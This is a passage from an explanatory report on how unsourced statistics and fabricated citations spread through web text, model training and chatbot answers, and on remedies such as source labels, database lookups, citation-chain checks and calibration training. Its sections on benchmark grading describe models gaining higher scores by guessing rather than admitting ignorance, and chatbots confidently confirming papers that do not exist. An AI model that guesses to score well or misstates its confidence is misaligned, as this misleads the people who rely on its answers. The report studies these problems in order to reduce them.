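The style of synthetic text may matter too. *Formality is Favored* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) found that when training texts conflict, models learn faster from formal text with few spelling mistakes. Chatbots usually write that way, so models might learn a figure faster from chatbot text than from a hurried forum post.

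#### When people copy the chatbot

The formula treats q as fixed, but a rise in p can raise q because people also learn figures from chatbots. When someone puts a chatbot's number in a report, the number appears in human-written text.

Le modelled this with a population in which some people put in the effort to find out facts for themselves, while others copy the model's answers. If that effort offsets 30% of the value of a correct answer, people switch to the model until its accuracy falls to 70%, when using it is no better than finding out for themselves. A model that gives each answer as often as it appears in its training text stays at 70% if fresh research supplies about 12% of the corpus. A model that gives the majority answer needs 32%, because text stating a new fact has to outnumber text stating the old one before the model repeats it.

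In this model, the result improves when people can easily check the chatbot's answers. Le tested the theory only in simulations of the same model, which provide little evidence about how real users behave.

### How much web text is synthetic

The value of s is hard to measure because web pages rarely state who or what wrote them. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) examines web pages from Common Crawl, using software that tries to recognise synthetic text. It tests two detectors on English pages from 30 crawls between 2019 and 2021, before capable language models existed, so any page the detectors flag in those crawls is a false alarm.

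Even a good detector's raw count needs correcting. If it flags a share F of pages, catches a share C of synthetic pages and wrongly flags a share W of human ones, the true share is

(F − W) / (C − W)

Suppose a detector flags 20% of pages as model-written and wrongly flags 2% of human-written pages. If it catches 80% of model-written pages, their true share is about 23%. If it catches only half, their share is about 38%. Testing the detector on pages that predate language models can measure its false alarm rate, but not how many pages by the newest models it misses.

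Using two detectors helps only partly. The study's statistical model assumes that the detectors miss synthetic pages independently, but texts that are easy for one to detect tend to be easy for the other. Two detectors that each catch 80% of synthetic pages would both flag 64% of them if their misses were independent, and up to 80% if they missed the same pages. The study leaves correcting for this overlap to future work.

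Counting the words that models produce avoids the need for detectors, but it doesn't show how much model-written text reaches the web. Schaeffer and colleagues write that ChatGPT alone produces a thousandth of all the words humanity produces each day. They cite a February 2024 post by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, which says that OpenAI generates about 100 billion words a day. That figure is nearly three years old, covers the whole company rather than ChatGPT alone, and includes private conversations that never reach the web.

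The average for the web may matter little for a particular figure. Nearly all the text on a question that nobody has researched, like most of StateGlobe's, may be synthetic. In that case s is close to 1, and what happens to the figure depends almost entirely on f.

#### What filtering can remove

Developers filter their pretraining data, and Schaeffer and colleagues expect better filters to limit model collapse. They add that leading companies already hold large amounts of human text from earlier years. These companies publish little about how they handle synthetic pages, so most of the public evidence comes from small experiments.

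*Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025) proposes using a detector during recursive training. *SynthSentry* (2026), which also tries to detect synthetic text in training data, points out that earlier studies of collapse give no procedure for telling whether an unlabelled corpus is contaminated.

Filters that select for typical text can increase the loss of rare words. When Le kept only the half of the synthetic text that OPT-125m rated most likely, the tenth generation's training text contained 5% of the original rare words, compared with 57% when the half was chosen at random. A popular unsourced statistic is typical text, so such a filter would probably keep it and discard rarer, better-supported claims.

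Even a perfect detector would only reduce s. It would remove accurate synthetic pages along with inaccurate ones, but leave the invented numbers that people had copied into their own writing.

### References to papers that don't exist

References to papers that don't exist are the best-documented fabrications by language models in published writing. They are easier to count than invented statistics because researchers can search for a title in a database.

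Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. They searched two large databases for each title, removed references to non-academic sources, and looked for the rest on Google Scholar. Some real papers always fail such a search, so the researchers measured how far the failure rate had risen above its level before the release of ChatGPT. They attribute the excess to language models:

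| Collection | Excess share of references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv (preprints, mainly in physics, mathematics and computing) | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology preprints) | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (social science and law preprints) | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (published biomedical papers) | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The estimate for the whole of 2025 is 146,932 invented references, assuming that the trend continued after August. The method can't show that a particular reference came from a model, but fields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing also had higher rates of invented references.

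Most of the affected papers contain only a few non-existent references among many real ones. An estimated 79% of the non-existent references in arXiv submissions pass moderation. Among bioRxiv preprints that later appeared in journals, 85% of the untraceable references remained in the published version.

Counts from 2026 suggest the problem is still growing. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) describes a study by Topaz and colleagues in *The Lancet* that found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 biomedical papers. The share of papers with fabricated references rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026.

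These rates are far lower than Zhao and colleagues' estimates, though both studies found a steep rise. In the four collections Zhao and colleagues studied, the share of papers with at least one invented reference rose by between 2 and 23 percentage points. Even the smallest increase is about nine times the *Lancet* rate for 2025. Topaz and colleagues counted references they had identified as fabricated, whereas Zhao and colleagues estimated an excess, which may explain part of the difference.

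Smaller studies found the same trend in computing. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found non-existent references in nearly 300 papers from three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. Half of those papers were from the most recent conference. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found that confirmed cases at SIGCSE TS, a computing education conference, rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026. One of its examples combines a real title with entirely wrong authors, an error that a search by title would miss.

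Similar errors appear outside academic publishing. In *A major KPMG report on AI*, Hale (June 2026) described AI hallucinations throughout a report by the consultancy KPMG.

#### How invented references spread

Google Scholar can create an entry for a work that appears only in other papers' reference lists. The entry looks much like that of a real paper and can collect citations. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of cited entries that match no real publication. Their method accepts a title as real if Google Scholar shows that several papers have cited it, so their count leaves out invented titles that have spread widely enough.

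Not all of these references began with a language model. In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, the librarian aarontay examined a non-existent paper with 43 citations on Google Scholar. Some of the citing papers were dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT. Those dates may be wrong, since the papers came from poor-quality sources, but people could easily have created such a reference by combining details from two similar papers or copying a garbled entry. The reference can then spread as people copy it without looking for the original, like the misprints that Simkin and Roychowdhury traced.

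Chatbots with web search can then wrongly confirm that the paper exists. When aarontay asked the free version of ChatGPT to find the paper, it said the paper existed and pointed to a page that only cited it. The paid version sometimes recognised the reference as false because it found a social media post in which the supposed authors had disowned it.

This shows how an invention can return through retrieval, but not whether new models learn it in pretraining. Zhao and colleagues warn that new models will learn it, because developers train on the same open-access papers, but they did not test this. Aarontay doubts that old false references are common enough in training text to have much effect. He suggests checking whether models produce known historical ones unusually often, which he had not seen anyone try.

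## Tracing figures to their sources

An unsourced statistic is harder to catch than an invented reference, which anyone can expose by searching for its title. The statistic often comes with a reference to a real document, so someone has to check whether that document, or any source it cites, contains data for the figure. Developers can make this easier by labeling training text with its source, having the model query a database when a user asks for a number, or checking the finished answer against the page it cites and the documents that page relies on.

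### Source labels in training

OLMoTrace searches a training corpus for the words of a model's finished answer. Khalifa and colleagues instead tried to make the model name its own source. They generated 100,000 short documents, each combining facts about two to four invented people, and gave each document an identifier. They trained TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on these documents, then fine-tuned it on questions about half of them, with answers that ended in the right document's identifier. They tested it on the other half.

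The position of the identifier made a large difference. The model cited poorly when the identifier appeared only once, at the beginning or end of a document, perhaps because it had linked the identifier to the whole document and not to each fact. With the identifier after every sentence, the model answered 89% of the questions correctly, and its first choice of document was right for 47% of those answers. The extra identifiers made the training text about 80% longer and made the model worse at predicting ordinary English. The software allowed only identifiers that existed in the corpus, so the model could not invent a document, though it could still cite the wrong one.

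In the main experiment, each fact appeared in only one document, but a popular statistic appears in hundreds. When Khalifa and colleagues copied facts into additional documents, the model's answers improved but its citations did not. Even a model that cited its sources perfectly could cite any of 348 documents that state the 80% biodiversity figure, and the user would learn where the model might have learned the figure but not whether anyone had measured it.

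Labels can also show a model what sort of document it is learning from, without requiring it to cite anything. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the name of the website, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of each document for the first 90% of pretraining, then left it out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without it. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens matched the average benchmark score of an ordinary model trained on 240 billion.

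Adding a website's address before a question also changed the model's answers. On a common-sense test, the model got 61% right with a trivia site's address and 54% with that of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts.

This is weak evidence about false claims. The model's score on TruthfulQA rose from 35.2% to 38.5%, but an ordinary model reached 37.8% with the extra text, and the researchers trained each model only once. Their method also trains the model to predict the document but not the label in front of it, so the model can learn what text from Wikipedia is like without learning to name Wikipedia as the source of a fact. Gao, Wettig and colleagues tested replacing the addresses with meaningless codes and concluded that the labels help mainly by grouping documents from the same source.

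A label could instead rate the document's quality, but studies disagree about whether this helps. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports that web addresses sped up training while quality scores made no noticeable difference. In *Beyond URLs* (2025), more finely graded quality scores did help. These scores rate whole documents, so a well-written report can score well even if it contains a baseless number.

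Labels seem to matter most when good text is scarce. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how much knowledge models could store from invented biographies. A model trained on each fact 100 times, with no other text, stored about 1 bit of knowledge per parameter. When they added seven tokens of junk for every useful token, the model stored about a twentieth as much. When they also put a marker in front of every useful passage, without explaining what it meant, the model stored about half the original amount. For a model with a billion parameters, the marker raises the total from roughly 50 million bits to 500 million.

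In this experiment, however, text counted as useful if its subjects came up often, as Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) point out in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. The text did not have to be true, so a popular unsourced statistic would easily meet that standard.

#### When reputable sites carry the figure

Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested labels that do indicate whether a statement is true. They fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion parameters on statements that defined a code name, such as "xyz", as a famous person. Each statement began with one of two tags, both random strings of letters. The training text also included questions and answers about the code names. The answers always agreed with definitions that had one tag and never with definitions that had the other.

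In a second round of training, the model was trained on new definitions, each carrying one of the two tags, but no questions. It later answered questions about the new code names more accurately if the definition had carried the reliable tag. The model had apparently learned from a source's record how much to rely on that source's new statements. The effect was small, and on a more direct question about the code names, the model did even better when the definition had carried a third tag it had not seen before, which the researchers could not explain.

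They also tried tags that were right only 95% of the time. The model then relied more on false definitions with the trusted tag than on true definitions with the distrusted one, even though the training questions contradicted those false definitions. The dataset was a toy one, but the result is directly relevant to the 80% figure, which appeared in reports from the World Bank and FAO and in leading journals. Those publishers are right about most things, so a model that had learned to rely on them might absorb the figure more strongly.

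A model can learn a publisher's record only if other text confirms or contradicts what the publisher states. Text about an unsourced statistic mostly repeats it, so the World Bank's use of the figure would look like one more accurate statement. (Labels may also have little effect either way. In the experiments by Slocum and colleagues, naming well-known institutions in false documents did not make models believe them much more.)

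Labels should work better against a site like StateGlobe, which has no good record. They would become less effective once a bank or a journal had repeated the site's numbers.

*Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) gives each news outlet a fixed credibility score and lists this as a limitation, since an outlet's reliability may vary by topic and over time. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) describes a benchmark, Learn2Discern, and raises the same objection to giving each source a single rating. A label for the 80% figure would have to describe the claim itself, for example by recording that the World Bank took it from elsewhere.

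### Answering from official databases

A language model can look up a figure instead of relying on what it learned in training. In *Knowing When to Ask*, Radhakrishnan, Chen and colleagues (2024) connected Google's Gemma models to Data Commons, Google's free collection of more than 250 billion data points from census bureaus, UN agencies and other public bodies. They released the resulting models as DataGemma.

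One version uses retrieval interleaved generation (RIG). The fine-tuned model writes a number from memory and a plain-English question that the number should answer. Software converts the question into a database query, and the user sees both the model's number and the official one. The other uses retrieval augmented generation (RAG). A small model breaks the user's question into simpler ones, software fetches the matching tables, and a larger model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, writes the answer with those tables in its input.

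| Version | Correct numbers without the database | Correct numbers with it |
|---|---|---|
| RIG, 7 billion parameters | 5% | 58% |
| RIG, 27 billion parameters | 17% | 59% |
| RAG, 9 billion parameters | 39% | 98.6% |
| RAG, 27 billion parameters | 39% | 98.9% |

The RAG results look far better partly because the test was easier. The researchers compared each number with the table the software had fetched, so a number copied correctly from an unsuitable table would pass. The 39% is for Gemini 1.5 Pro alone and is based on only 28 numbers. When the RAG system drew a conclusion from the numbers, such as which countries ranked highest, it was right about three-quarters of the time.

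The larger limitation is coverage. The RAG system used figures from Data Commons in only 24–29% of its answers to 101 test questions, mostly because the database lacked the data or the small model's queries were wrong. With RIG, more than a fifth of the retrieved numbers were wrong because of how Data Commons processed the question. It often returned a related statistic when it had nothing closer. For example, a question about biodiversity in Indigenous territories might return a figure for forest cover, and a user who saw the official source might not notice that the figure didn't answer the question.

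Human raters preferred the RIG answers to those of the original models in 62–76% of comparisons. Radhakrishnan and colleagues suspect this was partly because raters like statistics and the fine-tuned models gave more of them. If so, developers who train on such preferences could reward models for giving a number whether or not it is reliable.

#### Tests by statistical bodies

DataGemma used models from 2024, but chatbots still had trouble with official figures in more recent tests. Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues (2026), in *StatGPT*, a paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), asked ChatGPT for a table of economic growth in the G7 countries from 2018 to 2025. The request named the source, the latest issue of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook*. These are the results according to Conversable Economist's *StatGPT the dangers of asking AI about statistics* (2026):

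| How they asked | Number of requests | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatedly in one conversation | 10 | 34% |
| In separate conversations | 10 | 17% |
| In one conversation, with the publication supplied | 5 | 14% |

The percentages presumably count individual values, since scoring whole tables as right or wrong over five requests would give only multiples of 20%. Supplying the publication did not help, which is surprising given DataGemma's 99%. However, DataGemma received tables that software had already selected, while ChatGPT had to find the right values in a long report. The last row is a rough estimate because it is based on only five requests.

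The wrong answers were believable, and the IMF paper calls them "dangerously 'reasonable'". A group at MRS, the UK's Market Research Society, found similarly believable errors in a smaller test. According to Research Live's *Generative AI models mostly inaccurate when sourcing statistical data, finds trial*, the group asked several chatbots and search tools for the UK's gross domestic product in 1973. All the answers were within the expected range, but few were right, and no product was right repeatedly.

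The IMF's system, StatGPT, uses a language model only to translate the user's request into a query. The number comes from a statistical agency's database, and Tebrake and colleagues state that users receive the exact published figure every time. That guarantee doesn't cover the choice of figure, so a user could receive an exact copy of the wrong one. Tebrake (2025), in *Why the official statistics community needs StatGPT*, gives the example of a request for growth and inflation in the G7 countries, which could refer to data from 20 providers and to at least eight different measures, including gross domestic product and gross domestic income.

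Models no longer need special training to query a database. In September 2025, Google released a server that lets AI agents query Data Commons in a standard way. In *Access public data insights faster*, Moscoe (2026) announced a hosted version that users do not have to install.

A database is most useful for checking an unsourced statistic when it returns nothing, because the system can then report that no official figure exists, provided the model does not fill the gap from memory. Even a value found in an official database may not be a recent measurement. Most of the irrigated grain data that Puy and colleagues found in FAO's Aquastat had not changed since 1995. OECD's *Protecting data quality in the AI era of official statistics* (2026) warns that chatbots can drop the reference periods and footnotes that would reveal this.

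### Checking the cited page

A model can also change a number after retrieving the right one. To catch this, a team at the World Bank developed Proof-Carrying Numbers, which uses ordinary software to compare the figures in an answer with the data the model received. Each value comes with an identifier and a rule for how closely the answer must match. Suppose the database value is 61.8% and the rule allows rounding to a whole number:

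- If the model writes "62%" with the identifier, the software marks the number as verified.
- If it writes "63%" with the identifier, the software flags the number.
- If it writes "62%" without an identifier, the number appears with no mark, and the reader should treat it as unverified.

The World Bank's *Strengthening governance and trust in AI-based data dissemination with Proof-Carrying Numbers* contrasts its method with ordinary citations, which do not prove that the source contains the number. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (2025) calls numeric hallucination a "presentation-layer problem". This description fits a sound figure that the model altered when presenting it, but not a figure that was baseless to begin with. If somebody loaded the 80% claim into the reference data, the software would mark it as verified.

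Most web pages do not come with identifiers, so a checker has to read the cited passage and decide whether it supports the answer. The passage must give the same figure for the same quantity, place and period. This check is worth doing because models can cite a page without following what it says. Which?, a British consumer organisation, found that Microsoft's Copilot listed it as a source for a travel question but ignored the organisation's advice and relied on other research.

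Checking the cited page works well against fabricated figures. Anyone who opened Illingworth's poetry paper would see that the 27% figure isn't in it. An inherited figure usually passes this check, because people have already published it and a chatbot with web search can find a page that states it. For example, StateGlobe's pages fully supported the numbers ChatGPT took from them.

Comparing several pages can help when they disagree. *ConflictScore* (2026) evaluates a claim against each retrieved document separately, so a reader can see when some contradict it. It gives all documents equal weight, but in a preliminary experiment the researchers also had a model judge each document's trustworthiness before rewriting its answer. The model's score on TruthfulQA rose from 85.03 to 85.19, or about one more correct answer if they used all 817 questions.

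Before 2024, only two known documents questioned the 80% figure, so neither measure would have helped much. *The SMeL Test* (2025) sets a harder task, in which a model is given a single untrustworthy page that answers the question and should decline to copy from it. But under the test, models should also prefer trustworthy sites, which is where the 80% figure appeared.

A checker can also look for errors in the statistic itself, as models did when Pradhan and Goley asked them to review an analyst's message. But an "80%" given alone has no sample size or confidence interval to examine.

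### Following the chain to the data

A supporting page shows that somebody else has made the claim. To find out whether anyone measured it, the checker has to repeat the check on whatever that page cites. For the 80% biodiversity figure, the results depend on where the checker stops:

| Citation | What the cited document contains | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot cites the World Bank's 2008 report | The 80% claim | Yes |
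| World Bank cites the World Resources Institute | Seven Philippine communities kept over 80% of their forest | No |
| Chatbot cites FAO's 2009 report | The 80% claim | Yes |
| FAO cites the *Encyclopedia of Biodiversity* | Indigenous peoples live in nearly 80% of ecoregions | No |
| Chatbot cites the 2002 UN report | The 80% claim, with no source | Yes |

A one-step check covers only the source the chatbot cited, so the figure passes every time. A full-chain check also covers that source's own reference for the figure, and it turns up either a different claim or no reference at all. Software that searched only for "80%" would pass the World Bank's and FAO's citations too, because both cited sources contain the number.

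A full-chain check could follow this procedure:

1. Find the passage in the cited document and compare its number, quantity, place and period with the claim.
2. If the document produced the figure, examine its data and method, and check whether anyone has revised or withdrawn it.
3. If the document cites other sources for the figure, repeat the check on each of them.
4. If the document gives no source or does not contain the claim, record where the path ended.
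5. If no path reaches data, search for data independently of the citations.

Step 5 guards against rejecting a figure only because its citations are bad. Most citation paths for the claim that irrigation accounts for 70% of water withdrawals lead to no data, but Puy and colleagues found datasets elsewhere and calculated a range that includes 70%. If this step also finds nothing, the checker should report "no primary source found" rather than "false".

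Step 2 matters because a document can contain real data and still be unreliable. The OECD cites a 2025 study in which researchers asked ChatGPT to assess 217 retracted articles, 30 times each. None of the 6,510 assessments mentioned a retraction.

Tracing a single figure is usually manageable. The water network that Puy and colleagues built has 2,803 citations between 2,926 documents, or slightly less than one per document, so most chains do not branch much. Some branch more, as with the article that has 23 references for the 70% figure. In addition, 11% of the irrigation paths ended in a document that was impossible to obtain.

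Errors add up over a chain of citations. If a checker judges each citation correctly 95% of the time, with independent mistakes, it will get all of a five-citation chain right only about 77% of the time. Chatbots can do much of the reading, but they can also mistake a citation for a source. When aarontay asked the free version of ChatGPT to find a non-existent paper, it pointed to a page that only cited the paper.

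### Machine-readable records of claims and evidence

Checkers would not have to reconstruct these chains if authors recorded what each citation was for. In *CiTO, the Citation Typing Ontology*, Shotton (2010) proposed a standard vocabulary for this, with 23 labels that software can read, including "usesDataFrom", "citesAsAuthority" and "disagreesWith". A program could follow only the "usesDataFrom" links and report which documents lead to data.

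CiTO connects whole documents, so a report that took its map from one source and its 80% figure from another would need more detail to show which came from where. Authors also choose the labels, and someone who copied a reference without opening it could easily choose the wrong label.

Other schemes record individual claims. A nanopublication states one claim in a formal language, together with where it came from. Clark, Ciccarese and Goble (2014) object in *Micropublications* that this format leaves out the evidence. A micropublication can state a claim in ordinary English, with its qualifications, and link it to data, methods, supporting claims and challenges. Those links can continue from one publication to the next, back to the original evidence. Other people can add the record later without changing the article.

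The simplest valid micropublication is a statement and the name of whoever made it. "Indigenous territories hold 80% of the world's biodiversity (World Bank, 2008)" would qualify, so using the format does not make a claim well supported. Fuller records are more useful because software could follow their links and detect that none from the 80% claim leads to data.

Clark and colleagues explain that an earlier scheme, structured digital abstracts, faltered because authors had little incentive to put their claims in a formal language and poor tools for doing so. Micropublications take less effort because they accept ordinary English, but somebody still has to create the links. They were also designed for biomedical articles, and 162 of the 348 documents that contained the 80% figure were not journal articles.

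Language models could now draft such records with little human effort. But a model might link to data that does not exist, so each link would need the same check as any other citation.

Official statistics are easier to trace because the agency that produces a number can also publish its definition, period and revisions. StatGPT and Data Commons both depend on these records, and Tebrake and colleagues call for agencies to improve them. The records cover only what agencies measure, which leaves out most of the claims that circulate without a source.

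## Training models to express doubt or decline to answer

When nobody can trace a figure to any data, the most accurate answer a model can give is that no reliable figure is known. Models can easily produce this answer, but most of the tests developers use to compare them give no credit for it.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most benchmarks award one point for a correct answer and nothing for any other response, including "I don't know". If a model has a 20% chance of getting a statistic right, guessing earns 0.2 points on average, while declining earns none. Guessing scores better on average whenever the chance of being right is above zero, so Kalai and colleagues conclude that abstaining is never the best response under this kind of grading. A model that guesses when unsure will score higher than one that knows the same facts but declines.

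Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, including tests of graduate-level science, mathematics and software repair. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers from 1 to 10, and under its rubric, admitting ignorance may score lower than a "fair" answer that contains falsehoods. Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because when a search finds nothing conclusive, guessing still scores higher on average than declining to answer.

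### A penalty for wrong answers

Some exams, such as India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT, have deducted points for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose doing the same for models and stating the penalty in the question. The instructions would ask the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points.

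If the model's answer has a probability p of being correct, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t, so answering pays only when the model's confidence exceeds the threshold. At a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. A model that is 80% sure can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points from answering, but a model that is 60% sure can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 and should decline. (The paper gives the penalty at this threshold as 2, which must be a slip, since answering would then pay from 67% upwards.)

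| Threshold (t) | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score if 60% sure | If 80% sure | If 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

Other researchers had already built hallucination tests that penalise wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues want these penalties in the established benchmarks, because developers care most about those scores. They also want each test to state its confidence threshold for answering, since a hidden threshold would favour models that happened to be about as cautious as the test required. A model given the threshold can guess freely at 0 and answer only when very confident at 90%. Testers can check for this by asking the same questions at several thresholds and comparing the error rates. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioral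 calibration, and leave open whether existing models have it.

### How current models score

Jackson, Keating and colleagues at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, introduced a benchmark of this kind in *AA-Omniscience* (2025). It had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and business. The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which amounts to a threshold of 50%. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the current version has 3,000 questions, and models can't use web search or other tools.

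Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the autumn 2026 results of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with a score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 gave the most right answers of any model listed, but also more wrong ones than Gemini. The table compares these two with GPT-5.5, which had the highest accuracy in the results Artificial Analysis reported for the earlier version in April. Some of the shares are calculated from the published scores, and the last column shows what each model would have scored with a penalty of 3 points.

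| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Score | Score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 | 45 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 | 2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 20 | −54 |

Fable 5.1 would beat Gemini by 9 points under ordinary grading but lose by 43 with a penalty of 3. The last column is only illustrative, because the models might have declined more often if they had been told that mistakes would lose more points.

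Models have improved quickly on this test. When Artificial Analysis (2025) released the first results in November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above zero. The current version leaves out questions that had become too easy, and Artificial Analysis (2026) found that models score 2 points lower on it on average, so easier questions don't explain the improvement.

Artificial Analysis also reports a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. This rate can be misleading on its own, because a model that declined every question would score 0%. In September, the lowest rate Artificial Analysis listed was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that presumably declined nearly everything it did not know. Accuracy has the opposite weakness, because a model can raise its score by guessing. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model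 in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second in accuracy, behind Claude Fable 5.2, but that ranking doesn't show which of them guesses more.

Mainstream rankings have begun to penalize wrong answers, as Kalai and colleagues wanted. Since October 2026, accuracy on AA-Omniscience has counted for 10% of Artificial Analysis' general Intelligence Index, and avoiding hallucinations for another 5%. A separate Artificial Analysis index now lets models decline multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, one of the nine benchmarks that gave no credit for "I don't know". The general index still counts only correct answers on its version of that exam.

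### Rewarding accurate confidence

Training often has the same flaw as the benchmarks. In reinforcement learning for reasoning, developers commonly give a reward of 1 if the final answer matches an answer key and 0 if it doesn't, so a lucky guess earns as much as knowledge. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state its confidence along with its answer, and rewarded both. Their method is called RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. With q for the stated confidence, and c equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one,

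reward = c − (q − c)²

An answer given with full confidence earns 1 if it is correct and −1 if it is wrong. A wrong answer given with zero confidence earns 0.

If an answer has probability p of being correct, the average reward is highest when the model's stated confidence, q, equals p. A model that is right 60% of the time receives an average reward of 0.36 if it states 60% confidence, but only 0.20 if it always claims to be certain. When q equals p, the average reward is p², so the model also gets a higher reward by choosing the answer most likely to be correct.

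Not every penalty for poor calibration has this property. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the squared penalty works because it can never exceed 1. A logarithmic penalty has no upper limit. With that penalty, an answer with a 60% chance of being correct would earn about −0.07 on average, even if the model stated its confidence accurately. An answer certain to be wrong, given with zero confidence, would earn a higher score of 0, so training could push the model towards useless answers.

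Damani and colleagues tested RLCR on Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. They used 20,000 questions that require combining facts from two passages, and removed one or both passages from two-thirds of the examples, so the model often had to answer without the information it needed. They measured calibration error by grouping answers by stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy. An error of 0.03 means that the two differed by about 3 percentage points on average.

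| Version of the model | Accuracy, same kind of question | Calibration error | Accuracy, six other tests | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| After ordinary right-or-wrong rewards | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| After RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on familiar questions with almost no loss of accuracy. On other kinds of question, it halved the error that ordinary training left, but the remaining error of 21 points is still large. The model's stated confidence was also only a moderately good guide to which answers were right. On these other questions, a randomly chosen correct answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 68% of the time, where chance would give 50%. If the model declined to answer whenever its confidence was low, it would therefore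 withhold many correct answers.

### Measuring how much the answers vary

A model's stated confidence is not the only sign of doubt. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed a more exact version of asking the same question repeatedly, and it needs no extra training. Semantic entropy measures how widely a model's answers vary in meaning:

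1. Sample several answers to the same question. Farquhar and colleagues used ten.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, as judged by a language model. "Paris" and "It's Paris" belong together.
3. Estimate the probability of each group. The simplest way is to count its share of the answers.
4. Calculate the entropy, which is −Σ P ln P, where P is the probability of each group. It is zero if all the answers are in one group, and about 2.30 if ten answers fall into ten groups.

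A system can then decline, or run a search, when the entropy is high.

The answers in the following example are invented. One question is how much poetry improved memory in the paper by Illingworth and Jack, which did not study memory. The other is what share of the world's biodiversity is in Indigenous territories.

| Question | Ten sampled answers | Shares of the groups | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
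| Poetry and memory | 27% three times; 20% and 35% twice each; 15%, 40% and 60% once each | 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.70 |
| Biodiversity | "80%" six times; "80 percent" three times; "four-fifths" once | 1 | 0 |

With a cut-off of 1, the system would flag the fabricated figure but pass the inherited biodiversity figure. The biodiversity figure gets the best possible score because the model has learned it thoroughly, and the score doesn't depend on where the model learned it.

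Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect "confabulations", wrong claims that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next, and they write that it is not suited to "consistent errors learned from the training data". Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, a wrong answer had a higher semantic entropy than a correct one 79% of the time, compared with 69% for a measure that treated different wordings as different answers. The models were older ones, such as LLaMA 2. The tests counted errors of every kind, so the figure for confabulations alone is probably higher than 79%.

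Entropy can also be misleading for individual figures. When a model answered a question about the launch of a television service with "1998" once and "1 October 1998" other times, the software put the answers in different groups and wrongly flagged them. A well-supported statistic could look doubtful if the model sometimes gave it as 61.8% and sometimes as "about 60%". Entropy also doesn't measure how far apart the answers are, so ten estimates between 60% and 64% can look as uncertain as ten scattered from 5% to 95%. A model can also repeat a fabricated number consistently, as one instruction-trained model in Ansari's study did when it answered 17 almost every time.

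#### The same questions every day

The British fact-checker Full Fact has also repeated questions, but over weeks instead of seconds. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), it asked leading AI models the same questions every day for ten weeks. Fact-checkers then marked the answers to 22 of the questions by hand, covering topics from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. One of their five criteria was transparency, which included whether the chatbot communicated uncertainty and acknowledged its limitations.

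Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the main misinformation on the more sensitive subjects. But chatbots sometimes gave outdated information as current, including figures and policies that had changed. Several gave a rule that applied in one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere. The chatbots were inconsistent about naming their sources, and one model abandoned a coherent answer.

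Of these errors, the outdated figures are closest to the problem of unsourced statistics. An old figure may once have been correct, and a chatbot could repeat it every day without variation that would suggest doubt. Full Fact could identify such errors because its team had prepared benchmark answers. The report covers only 22 questions, so it gives examples of overconfidence but can't show how common it is.

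### "Commonly quoted" and "measured"

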